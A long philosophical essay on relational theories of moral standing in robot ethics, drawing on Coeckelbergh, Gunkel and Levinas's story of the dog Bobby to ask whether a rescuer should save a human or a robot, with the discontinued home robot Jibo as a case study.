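# Relational accounts of moral standing in robot ethics, and the choice between saving a human and saving a robot

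## Moral standing and why some ground it in relations

The prioritisation problem in robot ethics is whom a rescuer should save when a person and a companion robot are both in danger and there is time to reach only one. The question hardly arises if the robot is just an appliance, but it becomes a real one if the robot has some moral standing, meaning that it counts morally and others must take it into account. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, the criminal-law scholar Kamil Mamak (2021) applied several theories of moral standing to the question and described the relational approach as the most unclear on the point. The best-known versions of that approach come from the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna and David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University. Both hold, roughly, that a robot's standing depends on how people encounter it and live with it, rather than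 on findings about consciousness or anything else inside the machine.

### What it is to count

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake. Moral standing means the same thing. A moral patient is a being we can wrong, whether or not it can act rightly or wrongly itself. For example, a newborn baby has no duties and cannot behave badly, but someone who neglects it wrongs it.

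Standing is direct when others owe something to the being for its own sake. If someone kicks a cat, the reason to stop is the cat's pain. Scratching a neighbour's car is also wrong, but it wrongs the neighbour. The car has at most indirect standing, which rests on the standing of somebody else. Immanuel Kant held a similar view of animals. In a passage that Mamak quotes, he imagines a man who has a working dog killed once it is no longer useful to him. Kant says that the man breaches no duty to the dog but damages his own kindness, which he owes to other people. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, Kant's dog strictly has no moral status, since every reason for sparing it is for someone else's sake. But "indirect standing" is a useful label for the position, and writers such as Kate Darling have extended Kant's reasoning from animals to robots.

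### The properties approach

How does one find out whether a being has direct standing? The usual method is to look for some feature of the being itself. Coeckelbergh criticised this method at length in his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), where he called it the properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out its reasoning as an inference in three steps:

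1. Any being with a certain property, P, thereby has a certain moral status, S.
2. This particular being, E, has P.
3. Therefore E has S.

If P is the capacity to suffer and E is a dog, the argument becomes the familiar case against cruelty to dogs. Philosophers who disagree about much else reason this way. In the debate over animals, Peter Singer chose the capacity to suffer as the relevant property, while Tom Regan chose being the "subject of a life", which roughly means having wants, memories and a welfare of one's own. Coeckelbergh (2013) noted in *The Moral Standing of Machines* that Western culture used the same reasoning to argue for the emancipation of slaves, of women and, partly, of animals.

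The inference is valid, so a critic has to challenge the premises. The first premise requires a choice of property. In *Mark Coeckelbergh*, his review of the 2012 book, Gunkel (2013) observed that rationality, speech, consciousness and sentience have all had supporters. It is hard to find a property that sorts beings as most people would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the options for full moral status, the highest degree, which common sense grants to babies and to people with severe cognitive impairments but not to most animals. If full status requires sophisticated reasoning, babies lack it. If the potential for such reasoning is enough, babies have it, but people whose severe impairment is lifelong may not. If sentience is enough, most animals rank with humans. The entry concludes that no existing account has fully met the challenge of accounting for these common-sense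 judgments. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* adds that most of the candidate properties come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much of the property a being needs as well as which property it is.

Even if everyone agreed that moral standing depends on consciousness, they would still disagree about what consciousness is, as Mamak points out, and the same goes for self-awareness and intelligence. An engineer testing a robot for any of these properties would be looking for something nobody has satisfactorily defined.

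The second premise then faces the problem of other minds. Pain is an inner state, and an observer can judge it only from behaviour. The problem is worse with robots, because a designer can build a machine that winces and cries out on cue, and it may look much the same from outside whether or not it feels anything.

Those who ground moral standing in a being's properties have replies. John Danaher, whose proposal Mamak considers the most practical one available, argues that if a robot behaves roughly as beings with significant moral status behave, people should treat it as having that status too. Jeff Sebo, on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's account of his work, accepts even a high probability of sentience as grounds for moral status. The sceptical objections are also weaker than they seem. A vet who cannot tell whether a tortoise is in pain still treats its pain as relevant and examines the animal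 more closely. Coeckelbergh later conceded part of this. After the philosopher Steve Torrance commented on his book at a meeting in Birmingham in 2012, Coeckelbergh granted that his argument had relied on Descartes's demand for absolute certainty, and that this demand belongs to the way of thinking he was trying to leave behind.

Coeckelbergh also objected that the properties approach does not explain how people treat robots, a problem that would remain even if we were certain which properties robots have. Elderly people cuddle Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, and talk to it as they would to a baby or a pet. People who play with Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, take care that it does not fall. They usually know very well that they are holding a machine. On the properties approach, we can only tell them that they are mistaken, which Coeckelbergh said makes their conduct look merely childish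 or ignorant. A defender of properties can answer that people also weep at films, and that a fact about human psychology gives the seal no moral claim on anyone. Much of the later debate is about whether such experience is evidence about the robot's standing or only about the people who have it.

### Coeckelbergh on what comes before the judgement

Coeckelbergh developed his alternative in stages. In a 2010 paper, he kept properties but gave them a different role. The properties that count are "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" (a phrase Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote from that paper), within a social setting. If the robotic seal seems content when its owner strokes it, that apparent contentment is part of the moral situation, and nobody has to establish first whether the seal feels anything.

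Coeckelbergh took the further step of saying that standing simply consists in relations, such as the seal's ties to its owner, to the nursing home and to other machines, but then found this insufficient. A theorist who lists a robot's relations instead of its properties faces the same doubts about how anyone knows which ones matter, and whether the people involved experience them as the theorist describes. In his 2012 book, Coeckelbergh therefore warns against reading the relational approach as a better description of moral reality.

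So he began asking what has to be in place before a being can appear to someone as having moral standing, instead of what moral standing is. Gunkel calls this part of the project "transcendental" in Kant's sense, meaning that it examines the conditions that make something possible. These conditions include language, social relations and technology.

Suppose a woman in a nursing home has grown attached to her Paro, a robot that engineers designed to look like a seal pup. Well before anyone asks whether it has moral standing, the staff have been calling it "it" or "he", a machine or a companion, and her relatives have encouraged the attachment or made fun of it. They all share a culture that has long divided the world into humans and machines. Coeckelbergh calls this whole background of design, language, relationships and culture a "form of life", a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig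 Wittgenstein. A philosopher who tries to determine the robot's moral status does so after people have already begun treating it in these ways, and is shaped by the same culture.

On this view, calling a robot "just a machine" already takes a moral stance, and arguments alone will not change a robot's standing much. Coeckelbergh wrote that membership of the moral community "has to grow", and it grows as people come to talk and live differently. He did not claim that robots have standing now. Judging by the robots he knew in 2013, he doubted that robots would ever confront people as others in the full ethical sense, and he thought the treatment of animals was more urgent.

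### Gunkel on responding first

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that in social life, people first respond to another being, either as one who matters or as a thing, and only later "find" the property that is supposed to have justified the response. On the standard picture, by contrast, a person first establishes what a being is and then works out how to treat it.

A family that keeps a dog and eats pork did not compare the two animals before deciding how to treat them. If a guest asks about the difference, the family may mention how clever or affectionate the dog is, but they are defending treatment that came first. The usual theories start from what a being is and derive how we ought to treat it. In the terms philosophers take from David Hume, they derive an "ought" from an "is". Gunkel reverses the order and derives the "is" from an earlier "ought". His main inspiration is Emmanuel Levinas,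 the French philosopher who held that ethics comes before any knowledge of what the other being is.

Sven Nyholm, whose objection Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, accepts much of this as a description. He agrees that people probably do not start from neutral facts about others and then work out how to treat them. But he argues it does not follow that properties, especially mental ones, are unimportant to which treatment is appropriate. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a stronger charge. He argues that relationalism is the properties approach in disguise, because how people relate to a being depends on its properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to abolish properties, only to change their function. They suggest that the properties approach may instead be relationalism in disguise, with the properties that seem to cause our dealings with others really resulting from those dealings.

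This seems a fair reply to Sætra, but it is less effective against Nyholm. He is asking what makes a response the right one. An account of how people came to respond as they do cannot settle that, because they may be wrong, as the family may be about the pig.

The two relational authors also differ. Gunkel wants to open Levinas's category of the other to machines. He argues that the roles robots play in society can and should determine their standing, and he criticises views that rule machines out in advance. Coeckelbergh has focused less on the standing of machines and more on the language and technology through which people see them. They have also openly disagreed about how much control people have over moral standing. Gunkel had written of deciding who or what belongs to the "we", and Coeckelbergh replied that people can at most influence where the boundary forms, because nobody can simply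 declare or decide a being's standing. By 2023, however, Coeckelbergh was arguing that declarations of moral status help to create the status they declare, which is a little hard to square with his earlier reply. The two positions are compatible if a declaration takes effect only where a community's language and habits have made people ready to accept it, and that appears to be his view.

### Whether, how much, and who decides

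Judging whether to save a human or a robot requires separating three easily confused questions: whether a being counts morally, how much it counts, and who decides.

Mamak insists that whether a robot has moral standing is a separate question from where it ranks in a hierarchy of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways standing could come in degrees. The reasons for protecting a being might be weaker, or there might be fewer of them, so that it is wrong, for example, to cause a chicken pain but not to kill it. A robot could have this limited kind of standing and still have no claim to be rescued ahead of a person.

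The strength of the reason to save a being is an unreliable guide to its moral status. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold that death is far worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. A rescuer could therefore have a much stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit even if the two had equal status, because the human has more to lose. Mamak asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is destroyed but all its data remain stored online. If it is not, a rescuer might leave it behind without assigning it a lower status.

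Relational accounts differ most from their rivals on who decides whether a being has moral standing. If properties ground standing, a being has it whether or not anyone notices. On a relational account, humans help to create that standing by ascribing it. Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have all objected that moral judgements will then vary from one setting to the next, with no fixed criterion to correct them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh respond that a status people establish together becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at whim. This answers the worry about individuals, but it is less help when a whole society agrees to exclude someone. Coeckelbergh says that some ascriptions are better than others, but he leaves the comparison to judgement in particular situations and offers no general measure.

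The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to theories that ground moral status in special relationships, because moral status should give every moral agent a reason to protect the being, while a relationship gives reasons only to those in it. A parent has a special reason not to harm her own child, but a stranger must have a reason too. If the seal's standing lay wholly in its bond with the woman in the nursing home, a rescuer who had never met either of them would have no reason of his own to consider it. Coeckelbergh's version is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because the conditions he describes belong to a form of life that the rescuer shares. But he says this form of life still makes it hard to see robots as more than things, so it would direct the rescuer to the woman only as long as the culture stays as it is.

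## Levinas and the dog in the prison camp

Emmanuel Levinas spent much of the Second World War in a German prison camp. He had served in the French army, and the French uniform gave him and his fellow Jewish prisoners of war some protection from Nazi violence. In 1975 he published a short essay, "The Name of a Dog, or Natural Rights", about a stray that had visited the camp. Levinas meant his ethics for relations between human beings, and the essay is one of the few places where he discusses an animal in connection with it. Philosophers who want to extend that ethics to animals, and later to machines, have therefore read the essay closely.

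### Bobby

There were seventy men in the forestry unit. Levinas noticed that the camp's number was 1492, the year Spain expelled its Jews. Free people passed the prisoners, gave them work or orders, and sometimes even smiled. But he writes that all of them, including the women and children who glanced over, stripped the men of their human skin. The prisoners still worked, laughed, fell ill and got letters from France, but everyone outside saw them as a troop of apes.

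About halfway through their captivity, a dog the men called Bobby began to appear at morning assembly. He also waited for them to come back from work, and greeted them by jumping and barking. Levinas writes, "For him, there was no doubt that we were men" (English version quoted in Atterton, 2025, *'Without Genus'*). After a few weeks the guards chased the dog away.

Levinas calls Bobby "the last Kantian in Nazi Germany". Kant required people to treat one another as ends and never merely as means, and Bobby, alone among those around the camp, seemed to do so. But Levinas adds at once that the dog lacked the brain to universalise the maxims of his drives. Bobby was friendly by nature and could not step back from an impulse to ask whether everyone could act on the same principle, as a moral agent can in Kant's ethics.

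Earlier in the essay, Levinas describes the dogs of Exodus that kept silent on the night the Israelites left Egypt. He says such a dog has neither ethics nor logos (reason or speech), yet can attest to a person's dignity. He exclaims that there is "a transcendence in the animal", but the worth it reveals is that of the men. Levinas hardly considers what the men might have owed to Bobby.

So Levinas treats the dog, Bobby, as something close to a moral agent but does not call him one. Bobby could still be a moral patient. In Levinas's terms, whether anyone can wrong a dog depends on whether a dog has a face.

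### The face and its demand

Levinas used "the face" to mean the way another being confronts me and makes me responsible before I know what that being is. He did not mean physical features. Someone who notices another person's nose, chin and eye colour is, he said, looking at an object.

Suppose a stranger knocks at a farmhouse door at night and asks for water. The farmer doesn't know who he is and may never find out, but the stranger's presence has already interrupted his evening and made a demand on him. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas describes the first demand of the face as a prohibition on killing. The farmer is physically able to shut the door or reach for a gun, but he cannot undo the fact that someone has asked him for something.

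Perpich (2025), in *Ethics as the Task of Being Human*, makes this point with the biblical story of Cain, who pretends to doubt that he owes anything to the brother he has killed. She argues that his doubt cannot be sincere, because anyone who asks whether he owes anything to others is already under obligation. The moon owes the earth nothing and cannot deny a debt either. This is why responsibility does not begin with a promise or a choice. Jacques Derrida (1999), in *Adieu to Emmanuel Levinas*, stressed that for Levinas responsibility is "unlimited" and comes before a person's freedom.

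It is also asymmetrical. The farmer owes the stranger water whether or not the stranger would do the same for him, and he cannot demand in return everything he owes the stranger. In an interview in My Jewish Learning's *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, Levinas agreed that he owed more to the other than to himself, and quoted a Jewish proverb that the other's material needs are my spiritual needs. He also called ethics "against nature", because it forbids people to follow their natural will to put their own existence first. This suggests a further reason for denying Bobby full ethical agency, since a dog that greets people because it is friendly is not going against its nature.

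Levinas concludes that ethics precedes ontology, the study of what there is. Knowing what something is means classifying it with other things of the same kind, as one example among many. The people around the camp saw the prisoners this way, and the category they put them in kept them from responding. Levinas thinks that the other person's claim comes before any such classification and does not depend on its result. Gunkel draws his reversal of "is" and "ought" from this idea.

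Perpich's argument about Cain gives good support to the claim that people find themselves answerable before they have a theory of why. It helps less with the question of who can make them answerable, since the farmer might also go to the door for a whining dog, or for a talking doll that a child had left on the step.

### Whether a dog has a face

Three graduate students from the University of Warwick asked Levinas about animals in the summer of 1986, in an interview published as "The Paradox of Morality". His answers were hesitant. He said that one cannot entirely refuse an animal a face, and that people understand a dog through its face. But he said that the face is not in its purest form in a dog, and that the human face has priority. When asked whether a snake has a face, he said he did not know and that the question needed a more specific analysis. He thought that ethics extends to all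 living beings, at least in that people should not make animals suffer needlessly, but he took human ethics as the prototype for this concern.

"Priority" here could mean that people first learn what a face is from other humans and then recognise something like it in a dog. That reading concerns how people come to know moral demands, and it does not settle how much the dog's demand weighs. "Priority" could also mean that the human's demand weighs more. Levinas's remark about the prototype fits the first reading, while his remark that the face is less pure in the dog suggests the second. He did not say whether a person should help the human or the dog if both were in danger.

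*Totality and Infinity* states more firmly that only man could be absolutely foreign to me, and it describes ethics as a relationship "of man to man". Atterton, a philosopher at San Diego State University, argues that this conflicts with the rest of the book. Levinas also writes that the stranger and I have no concept in common and are both "without genus". Classifying the other person as a member of my kind means comparing the two of us, and on Levinas's account comparison destroys the otherness on which the ethical demand rests. "Human" is such a classification, so requiring the Other to be human brings back the shared kind that Levinas had ruled out. Atterton concludes that being human may be sufficient for being an Other but cannot be necessary.

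Levinas gave a reply of sorts in a 1962 discussion, when he said that the concept of man has only an extension, "human fraternity". That is, the word picks out certain beings without naming any feature they share. Atterton answers that Levinas means fraternity as a kinship "outside of all biology", so it could extend beyond the human species.

Atterton also treats Bobby's supposed deficiency as an advantage. The dog probably had no concept of a human being, so he could welcome the prisoners without classifying them, while the people who had the concept used it to exclude them. This seems right, and it makes Levinas's remark about the dog's brain look odd, because he holds that responsibility comes before concepts and yet faults the dog for being unable to universalise. Levinas could still say that responsibility means going against one's own interest and that Bobby never did this. But that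 reason concerns what it takes to be an agent and does not show that a dog cannot confront a person with a demand.

Derrida went further in a 1997 lecture. He was surprised that Levinas, a philosopher so preoccupied with the other, remained so centred on humans, and asked whether the animal is not "more other still" than a person whom I recognise as my neighbour. Atterton also wants more room for animals, but he rejects this argument. If otherness does not come from comparison, it has no degrees, and a cat cannot have more of it than a person. By the same reasoning, an animal that counted as an Other at all could not rank below a human in otherness.

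### The third party

So far the encounter has involved only two. If a prisoner has one piece of bread and a starving man is beside him, Levinas's ethics is extreme but simple because, as Perpich says, we would owe everything to the only other person in the world. If a second starving man sits down, he is what Levinas calls the third party, the further other whose presence forces me to compare claims and so to seek justice. The prisoner cannot give the whole piece to both men, so he has to ask who is weaker, or whether one of them has already taken the other's ration.

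In *Totality and Infinity*, the third party is present from the beginning, because the face of one person already brings in the claims of everyone else. *Otherwise than Being* (1974) gives more attention to the difficulty this creates. Each person is beyond comparison in the face-to-face relation, but now people have to be compared, which Levinas calls "comparing incomparables". This requires a common measure and a way to establish the facts, so the kind of knowledge that was secondary in the encounter becomes indispensable. Over time, it also requires laws, courts and a state. For Levinas, these institutions exist because people are responsible to more than one other person at a time. Under them, the prisoner himself also counts as one of the people among whom the bread must be shared.

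Perpich thinks that Levinas offers no algorithm for dividing the bread, and that he leaves most of what we call practical ethics to politics. She mentions the questions of who has done what to whom and whose claims should have the most weight. Those are the right questions, but a rule would have to answer them. *Otherwise than Being* does say that a just society makes no distinction between those who are near and those who are far off, while nobody may pass by the one who is closest. These two requirements may conflict if a rescuer has to choose between a companion within arm's reach and a stranger at the far end of a corridor.

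The argument rules out any procedure that leaves one of the hungry men out of the comparison, as the people around the camp left out the prisoners. It also seems to imply that the man who gets less bread still has a claim on the prisoner after a fair decision, because the comparison limits what the prisoner can do for him but doesn't show that his demand was never real. But neither consequence puts one claimant ahead of another.

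If Bobby joins the two men and a dog has no face, the prisoner can divide the bread between the men and give Bobby whatever they leave. If a dog does have a face, Bobby is another claimant, and his share depends on a standard of comparison that Levinas does not supply. Most people would feed the men first, and there are good reasons to do so, such as how much each claimant would suffer and lose by dying. But these reasons are facts about the claimants, the same kind of facts that the properties approach uses. A follower of Levinas can admit them once the third party has arrived, because justice requires comparison, but would then find it harder to maintain that a being's properties have no bearing on how we should treat it.

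### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel face the animals

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, took the step that Levinas had left to further analysis. Besides the doubts about other minds, they had two further objections to the usual arguments for animals. One was that those arguments start from humans. Singer and Regan each begin with a feature of human life and then ask which animals are similar enough, so Coeckelbergh and Gunkel objected that other beings matter only so far as they resemble us. This fault differs from the speciesism that Singer himself attacked, which is giving the same suffering less weight because an animal feels it.

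They also complained that by the time anyone asks an ethical question, somebody has already decided who can be the subject of one. They repeated the ecologist Aldo Leopold's reminder that Odysseus, home from Troy, hanged a dozen slave-girls on one rope. His society saw no question of right and wrong in this, because the girls were property. Derrida had observed that a great deal depends on the difference between the words "who" and "what". In a footnote, they cited a reader who asked the *Chicago Manual of Style* whether to use "who" or "that" for a zombie, and was told that the writer decides how much humanity to invest in the zombie.

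They therefore turned to Coeckelbergh's question about what has to be in place before a being can count, and drew on Levinas to address it. For Levinas, the problem of other minds is no obstacle, because ethics starts from the fact that the other exceeds what I can know. A cook who drops a lobster into boiling water can be troubled by the noise from the pot without knowing whether it is a cry or a reflex. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel kept this structure but dropped the restriction to humans. Their 2016 paper, *Response to "The Problem of the Question About Animal Ethics"*, calls this use of Levinas against himself a "philosophical blasphemy". Gunkel had already asked whether machines, too, could be others in this sense.

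Coeckelbergh's second stated departure from Levinas is that we should look beyond the relation between an I and a you. This is a little unfair to Levinas, whose third party already extends that relation, but the third party only adds further claimants. Coeckelbergh adds the form of life in which anyone can appear as a claimant, including the places where people keep animals. The simplest example is a proper name, which brings a dog closer to us, whereas people can treat a nameless pig as raw material for food. On this view, the prisoners had already brought the stray closer to them when they decided to call him Bobby.

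The two halves of this account are hard to reconcile. For Levinas, the face can confront people whatever they think or say, and even against all their habits. But if a being's power to confront us depends on whether we have named it and where we keep it, the pig in the shed may have no face for the farmer, in which case the farmer has overlooked nothing. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel plainly do not want that result, since they wrote the paper to criticise such exclusions. They could say that naming affects only whether people notice the face, but then something other than naming has to explain why the face is there.

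### Replies to "Facing Animals"

The philosopher Michał Piekarski published a reply in the same journal in 2016. He criticized Coeckelbergh and Gunkel for taking an empirical approach instead of asking what makes moral standing possible. They answered that they had been asking exactly this. They also rejected his treatment of language as speech, a capacity essential to human beings, because that would make language one more property that animals lack. They used "language" to mean the human power to name things and so to frame how those things appear.

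The real disagreement is about the motive for caring about others. Piekarski proposed an "ethics of commitment" in which I am committed to the other because I am committed to myself. I refrain from abusing an animal because I want to be a better person, and it makes no difference who or what the animal is. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel agreed that it makes no difference, but objected that the obligation comes first from the other. Piekarski's account starts with my own character, which Levinas would have called an ethics of the Same.

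Piekarski's version has the practical advantage of working even when the animal makes no impression on anyone, because a person who wants to be decent has a reason to treat the unnamed pig well. But a farmer who stops beating a pig only to improve himself leaves the pig out of his reasons, much as Kant did with the old working dog. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's objection seems right on this point, although they leave open the possibility of a virtue ethics less concerned with the self.

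John Danaher, who discussed the paper on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), began by observing that people who are wrong about moral status may either mistreat a being that matters or burden themselves with duties they do not have. The slaves, women and children in *Facing Animals* are examples of the first mistake, and the case for openness to others is strongest there. The second mistake does little harm when there are enough resources for everyone, but when there are not, anything given to a being with no real claim leaves less for others.

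### A direct or an indirect argument

Coeckelbergh later suspected that Levinas, his own source, ultimately relies on direct moral standing. The argument looks indirect at first, because the farmer helps in response to an encounter, without first establishing any fact about the stranger's inner nature. But Coeckelbergh thought the encounter seemed to rest on an absolute foundation, the human being as Other with a capital O. On that reading the argument is "extremely direct", because it relies on a single property, otherness, and perhaps also on the humanity of the person who has to respond. He added that this held only if his interpretation made sense at all.

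"Direct" has two meanings here, which is part of the difficulty. In the usual sense, Levinas's argument is direct, since the farmer owes the water to the stranger, and the duty doesn't depend on the farmer's own character or anyone else's interests. This separates Levinas from Piekarski and from Kant on dogs. But Coeckelbergh also uses "direct" for standing that rests on what a being is in itself, regardless of who encounters it. Whether Levinas's argument is direct in that sense depends on whether otherness is a property.

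Levinas would deny that otherness is a property. He says that the otherness of the Other does not depend on any quality that would distinguish him from me. But Atterton, who defends this idea, describes otherness as "intrinsic to those things that have it", which sounds much like a property. Restricting otherness to humans strengthens Coeckelbergh's suspicion. If all humans have otherness and nothing else does, it can serve as the P in the three-step inference that Coeckelbergh set out to replace. Without the restriction, otherness no longer separates humans from everything else, but Levinas's readers then need another way to tell a face from something that merely looks like one.

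Coeckelbergh's solution is to keep the encounter but drop the foundation. Moral consideration would be based on the human experience of meeting another being but directed towards that being, which he calls "other-directed" as opposed to "other-based". He accepts that this view probably has to assume that the human having the experience has some direct moral standing. For animals and robots this may be enough, because it gives people a reason to take their own hesitation seriously.

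The camp is a harder case for a view based on experience. The people who passed the prisoners did not experience them as fellow men, or suppressed that experience, but still wronged them. Levinas can say this because, on his account, the ethical demand was there whether or not anyone felt it. A defender of the experience-based view has to say that the passers-by ought to have felt something they did not feel, and the obvious reason is that the prisoners were suffering human beings.

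## Whether the family robot Jibo can be an "other"

Jibo, a talking robot that cost $899, greeted families because its makers had programmed it to, whereas Bobby greeted the prisoners because he was a friendly dog. David Gunkel used Jibo as an example in *Robot Rights* (2018) because its makers had advertised it as something between a thing and a member of the family. If a machine can ever be an "other" in Levinas's sense, a robot that people partly treat as family is a likely candidate.

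### What Jibo was

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created Jibo, a robot about eleven inches tall with a round screen for a face. It stood on a desk or kitchen counter. According to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, it recognised people and used their names, leaned in when it answered a question, and purred when someone stroked its head.

Jibo did less than its makers had promised. According to Quartz's *My long-awaited robot friend made me wonder what it means to live*, the 2014 launch video showed Jibo making video calls and ordering takeaway food. The reviewer found that it could dance, tell a corny joke and give the height of the Empire State Building, but could not make a call. A company spokesperson said that Jibo was a companion and not a servant.

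The announcer in that video placed Jibo somewhere between your toothbrush and your family. *JIBO can't wait to meet you* (2014), a forum post from the week of the launch, describes scenes in which the robot stands in for an absent relative at Thanksgiving dinner and reads to a child at bedtime. The HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) plays an excerpt in which Breazeal imagines technology that helps you "like a partner rather than simply being a tool".

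The company raised about $3.7 million from the public and, according to The Robot Report, $73 million in venture capital. The first backers received their robots in September 2017, but by then Amazon was selling its Echo speaker for nearly $700 less. In November 2018 the company closed and sold its technology to the investment firm SQN Venture Partners.

Jibo depended on the company's servers. In March 2019, owners' robots played a farewell message that said the servers would soon be shut down and added, "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together." Nobody gave the owners a shutdown date. The Verge Today reported that nearly three months later the robots were still working more or less as before.

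Some owners grieved. Science Borealis' *When your robot breaks your heart* quotes one who wrote that "Jibo is family". Such posts are not a fair sample, because buyers who had stopped using the robot had no reason to post. Christal White of Bedford, Texas, is a more interesting witness because she had grown tired of hers. It interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband had talked about moving it to an empty guest bedroom. Then they heard about the servers. "My heart broke," she said in WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*. She compared Jibo to a husband's annoying dog that you realize you loved all along.

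For *Death of a Robot*, researchers removed the identifying details from Twitter messages of mourning and asked people whether each one concerned a person, an animal, a robot or another object. Jibo was one of the discontinued robots that prompted the study. Participants took most of the messages to be about people. Mourners use many stock phrases, so the result is better evidence of the language people use for robots than of how much they grieve.

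Anki, another maker of home robots, shut down abruptly soon after Jibo's farewell. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* called it the third leading contender in that market to fail in about a year. Families were becoming attached to their robots, and those attachments could end if the company that made the robot ran out of money.

### Can robots have rights, and should they?

Gunkel developed his argument over three books. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he objected to deciding what a machine is before asking whether it counts morally. Following Levinas, he held that we encounter others before we classify them, so nobody can list the possible others in advance. He concluded that "anything might take on a face" (quoted in Barrow 2022, *Thinking unwise*). This is a reason not to exclude machines beforehand, but it does not show that any particular machine has a face.

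*Robot Rights* divides the usual question into whether robots can have rights and whether they should. The first concerns what robots are or could become, and the second concerns what people ought to do. Each of the four combinations of answers has defenders.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk answer no to both whether robots can have rights and whether they should. They say that a person may fall in love with an espresso machine without giving anyone a reason to grant it rights. Someone who thinks sentience is what matters will probably answer yes to both questions, at least for a future robot that is sentient. Joanna Bryson thinks people should keep machines as tools even if they could one day qualify for rights, a position Gunkel sums up as being "obligated not to be obligated by them". Kate Darling, by contrast, would protect robots that have no inner life, partly because mistreating them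 may harm the people who do it.

Gunkel refuses to derive whether robots should have rights from whether they can have them. He therefore rejects both the sentience theorist's argument for robot rights and the argument that robots should have no rights because they are only machines. He also objects to Bryson and Darling, who keep the two questions separate. Bryson's rule, he says, asks people to suppress responses they will have anyway. Barrow mentions such a response among soldiers, who held a funeral for a military robot called Boomer and awarded it two medals. Darling's proposal protects the robot for the sake of humans, whereas Gunkel wants a response owed to the robot itself. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima et al., 2021) therefore describes his approach as direct.

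For Gunkel, what matters is how the thing I meet "comes to appear or supervene before me" and how I decide to respond. Barrow reads him as replacing the question of whether robots can have rights with the question of whether they should. The book's reviewer on the LSE blog, who quotes this passage, thinks he sets both questions aside. Barrow's reading suggests that philosophers could find a general answer about robots, whereas on the reviewer's reading people can answer only in particular encounters. Gunkel's later remarks fit the reviewer's reading better. In *2020*, published in The MIT Press Reader, he asked whether robots, or even one particular robot, can or should have rights, and wrote that he could not answer.

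The rights in question may also be modest. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute that robots might share some claims or immunities with humans, but that their full set would perhaps be very different. So Jibo might have a claim against someone who wanted to smash it for fun, but no claim to expensive repairs.

In the third book, *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel argues that the problem is the division of the world into persons and things, so reclassifying a robot such as Jibo as a person would not solve it. He looks instead to indigenous traditions that treat machines as kin. Elsewhere he has described social robots as something in between, neither instruments nor moral subjects. *Artefacts of Change* (2025) similarly describes humanoid robots as "more than a tool, yet less than human".

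Jibo's makers had a commercial reason to put it in that space, so their slogan is weak evidence that it belonged there. How people behaved once they had a Jibo at home is better evidence.

### One household with a Jibo

White's children danced and played word games with Jibo, while she lost patience with it. None of them needed a theory of machine consciousness to do so. On Gunkel's account, these responses gave Jibo a place in the household, and the family had to take responsibility for that. If they had gone ahead and moved it to the guest bedroom, Gunkel says, they would have owed it a response, and "it's only a machine" would not have excused them from giving one. He does not say whether the move would have been wrong.

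Jibo was a playmate for the children and a nuisance for their mother, so its standing in the house as a whole is unclear. White's feelings also changed when she heard about the servers, although the robot itself had not changed. If standing follows the relation, the news seems to have raised Jibo's standing in her home office. She instead described the change as discovering a love that was already there. That is more plausible, but it means a person can misjudge her own relation to a robot, so her response at any one moment cannot settle what she owes it.

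Barrow raises another difficulty by asking on what grounds a relationist could condemn a stranger who mistreats a family's Jibo. If a burglar smashes it, he damages the family's property and upsets the children, but those are wrongs to people. Gunkel could answer that Jibo would turn and greet the burglar too, so the burglar has had an encounter of his own and has refused to respond. This seems a good answer for the burglar, but it does not cover an investor who has never been in a room with a Jibo and decides to switch off the servers. On an account that rests on encounters, the investor can wrong the owners, but it is hard to see how he wrongs the robots.

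Another problem is whether an identical Jibo, still in its box at the warehouse, has the same standing as the family's. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, considers the same problem with Paro, the robotic seal. If only actual relationships create obligations, an owner has duties to his own Paro and none to the others. If the potential for a relationship is enough, every Paro counts, but then standing depends on a property that the robot has before anyone meets it, and relationalists wanted to avoid relying on properties.

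### A robot that engineers designed for relationships

Social robots fit Sætra's broader charge that relationalism is the properties approach in disguise, because engineers give them features that encourage people to relate to them. IEEE Spectrum's *Cynthia Breazeal Unveils Jibo, a Social Robot for the Home* reported at the launch that Jibo's secret was emotion, not its processors or sensors. Jibo's designers chose the purr and the lean before any family felt affection for it. If Jibo's standing depends on that affection, it seems to depend indirectly on the features that produced it.

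Sætra then asks which properties the relationalist has in mind. If a relationship requires real capacities for mutual exchange, even the most sophisticated robots do not qualify. If apparent capacities are enough, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away* may qualify, and so may a child's security blanket. The relationalist could exclude the blanket by requiring that a thing respond to people, but would then be relying on another property.

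In *Humans and Robots* (2020), Sven Nyholm objects that mental properties help to determine which treatment is appropriate, whatever causes relationships and even if people respond to others before considering those properties. It would be cruel to leave a sociable dog alone in the guest bedroom day after day because it had interrupted some phone calls, and much worse to do that to a grandmother. Most people would not call it cruel to leave Jibo there, and the obvious explanation is that Jibo does not get lonely. That judgement would not change even if Jibo's place in the family were as secure as the dog's.

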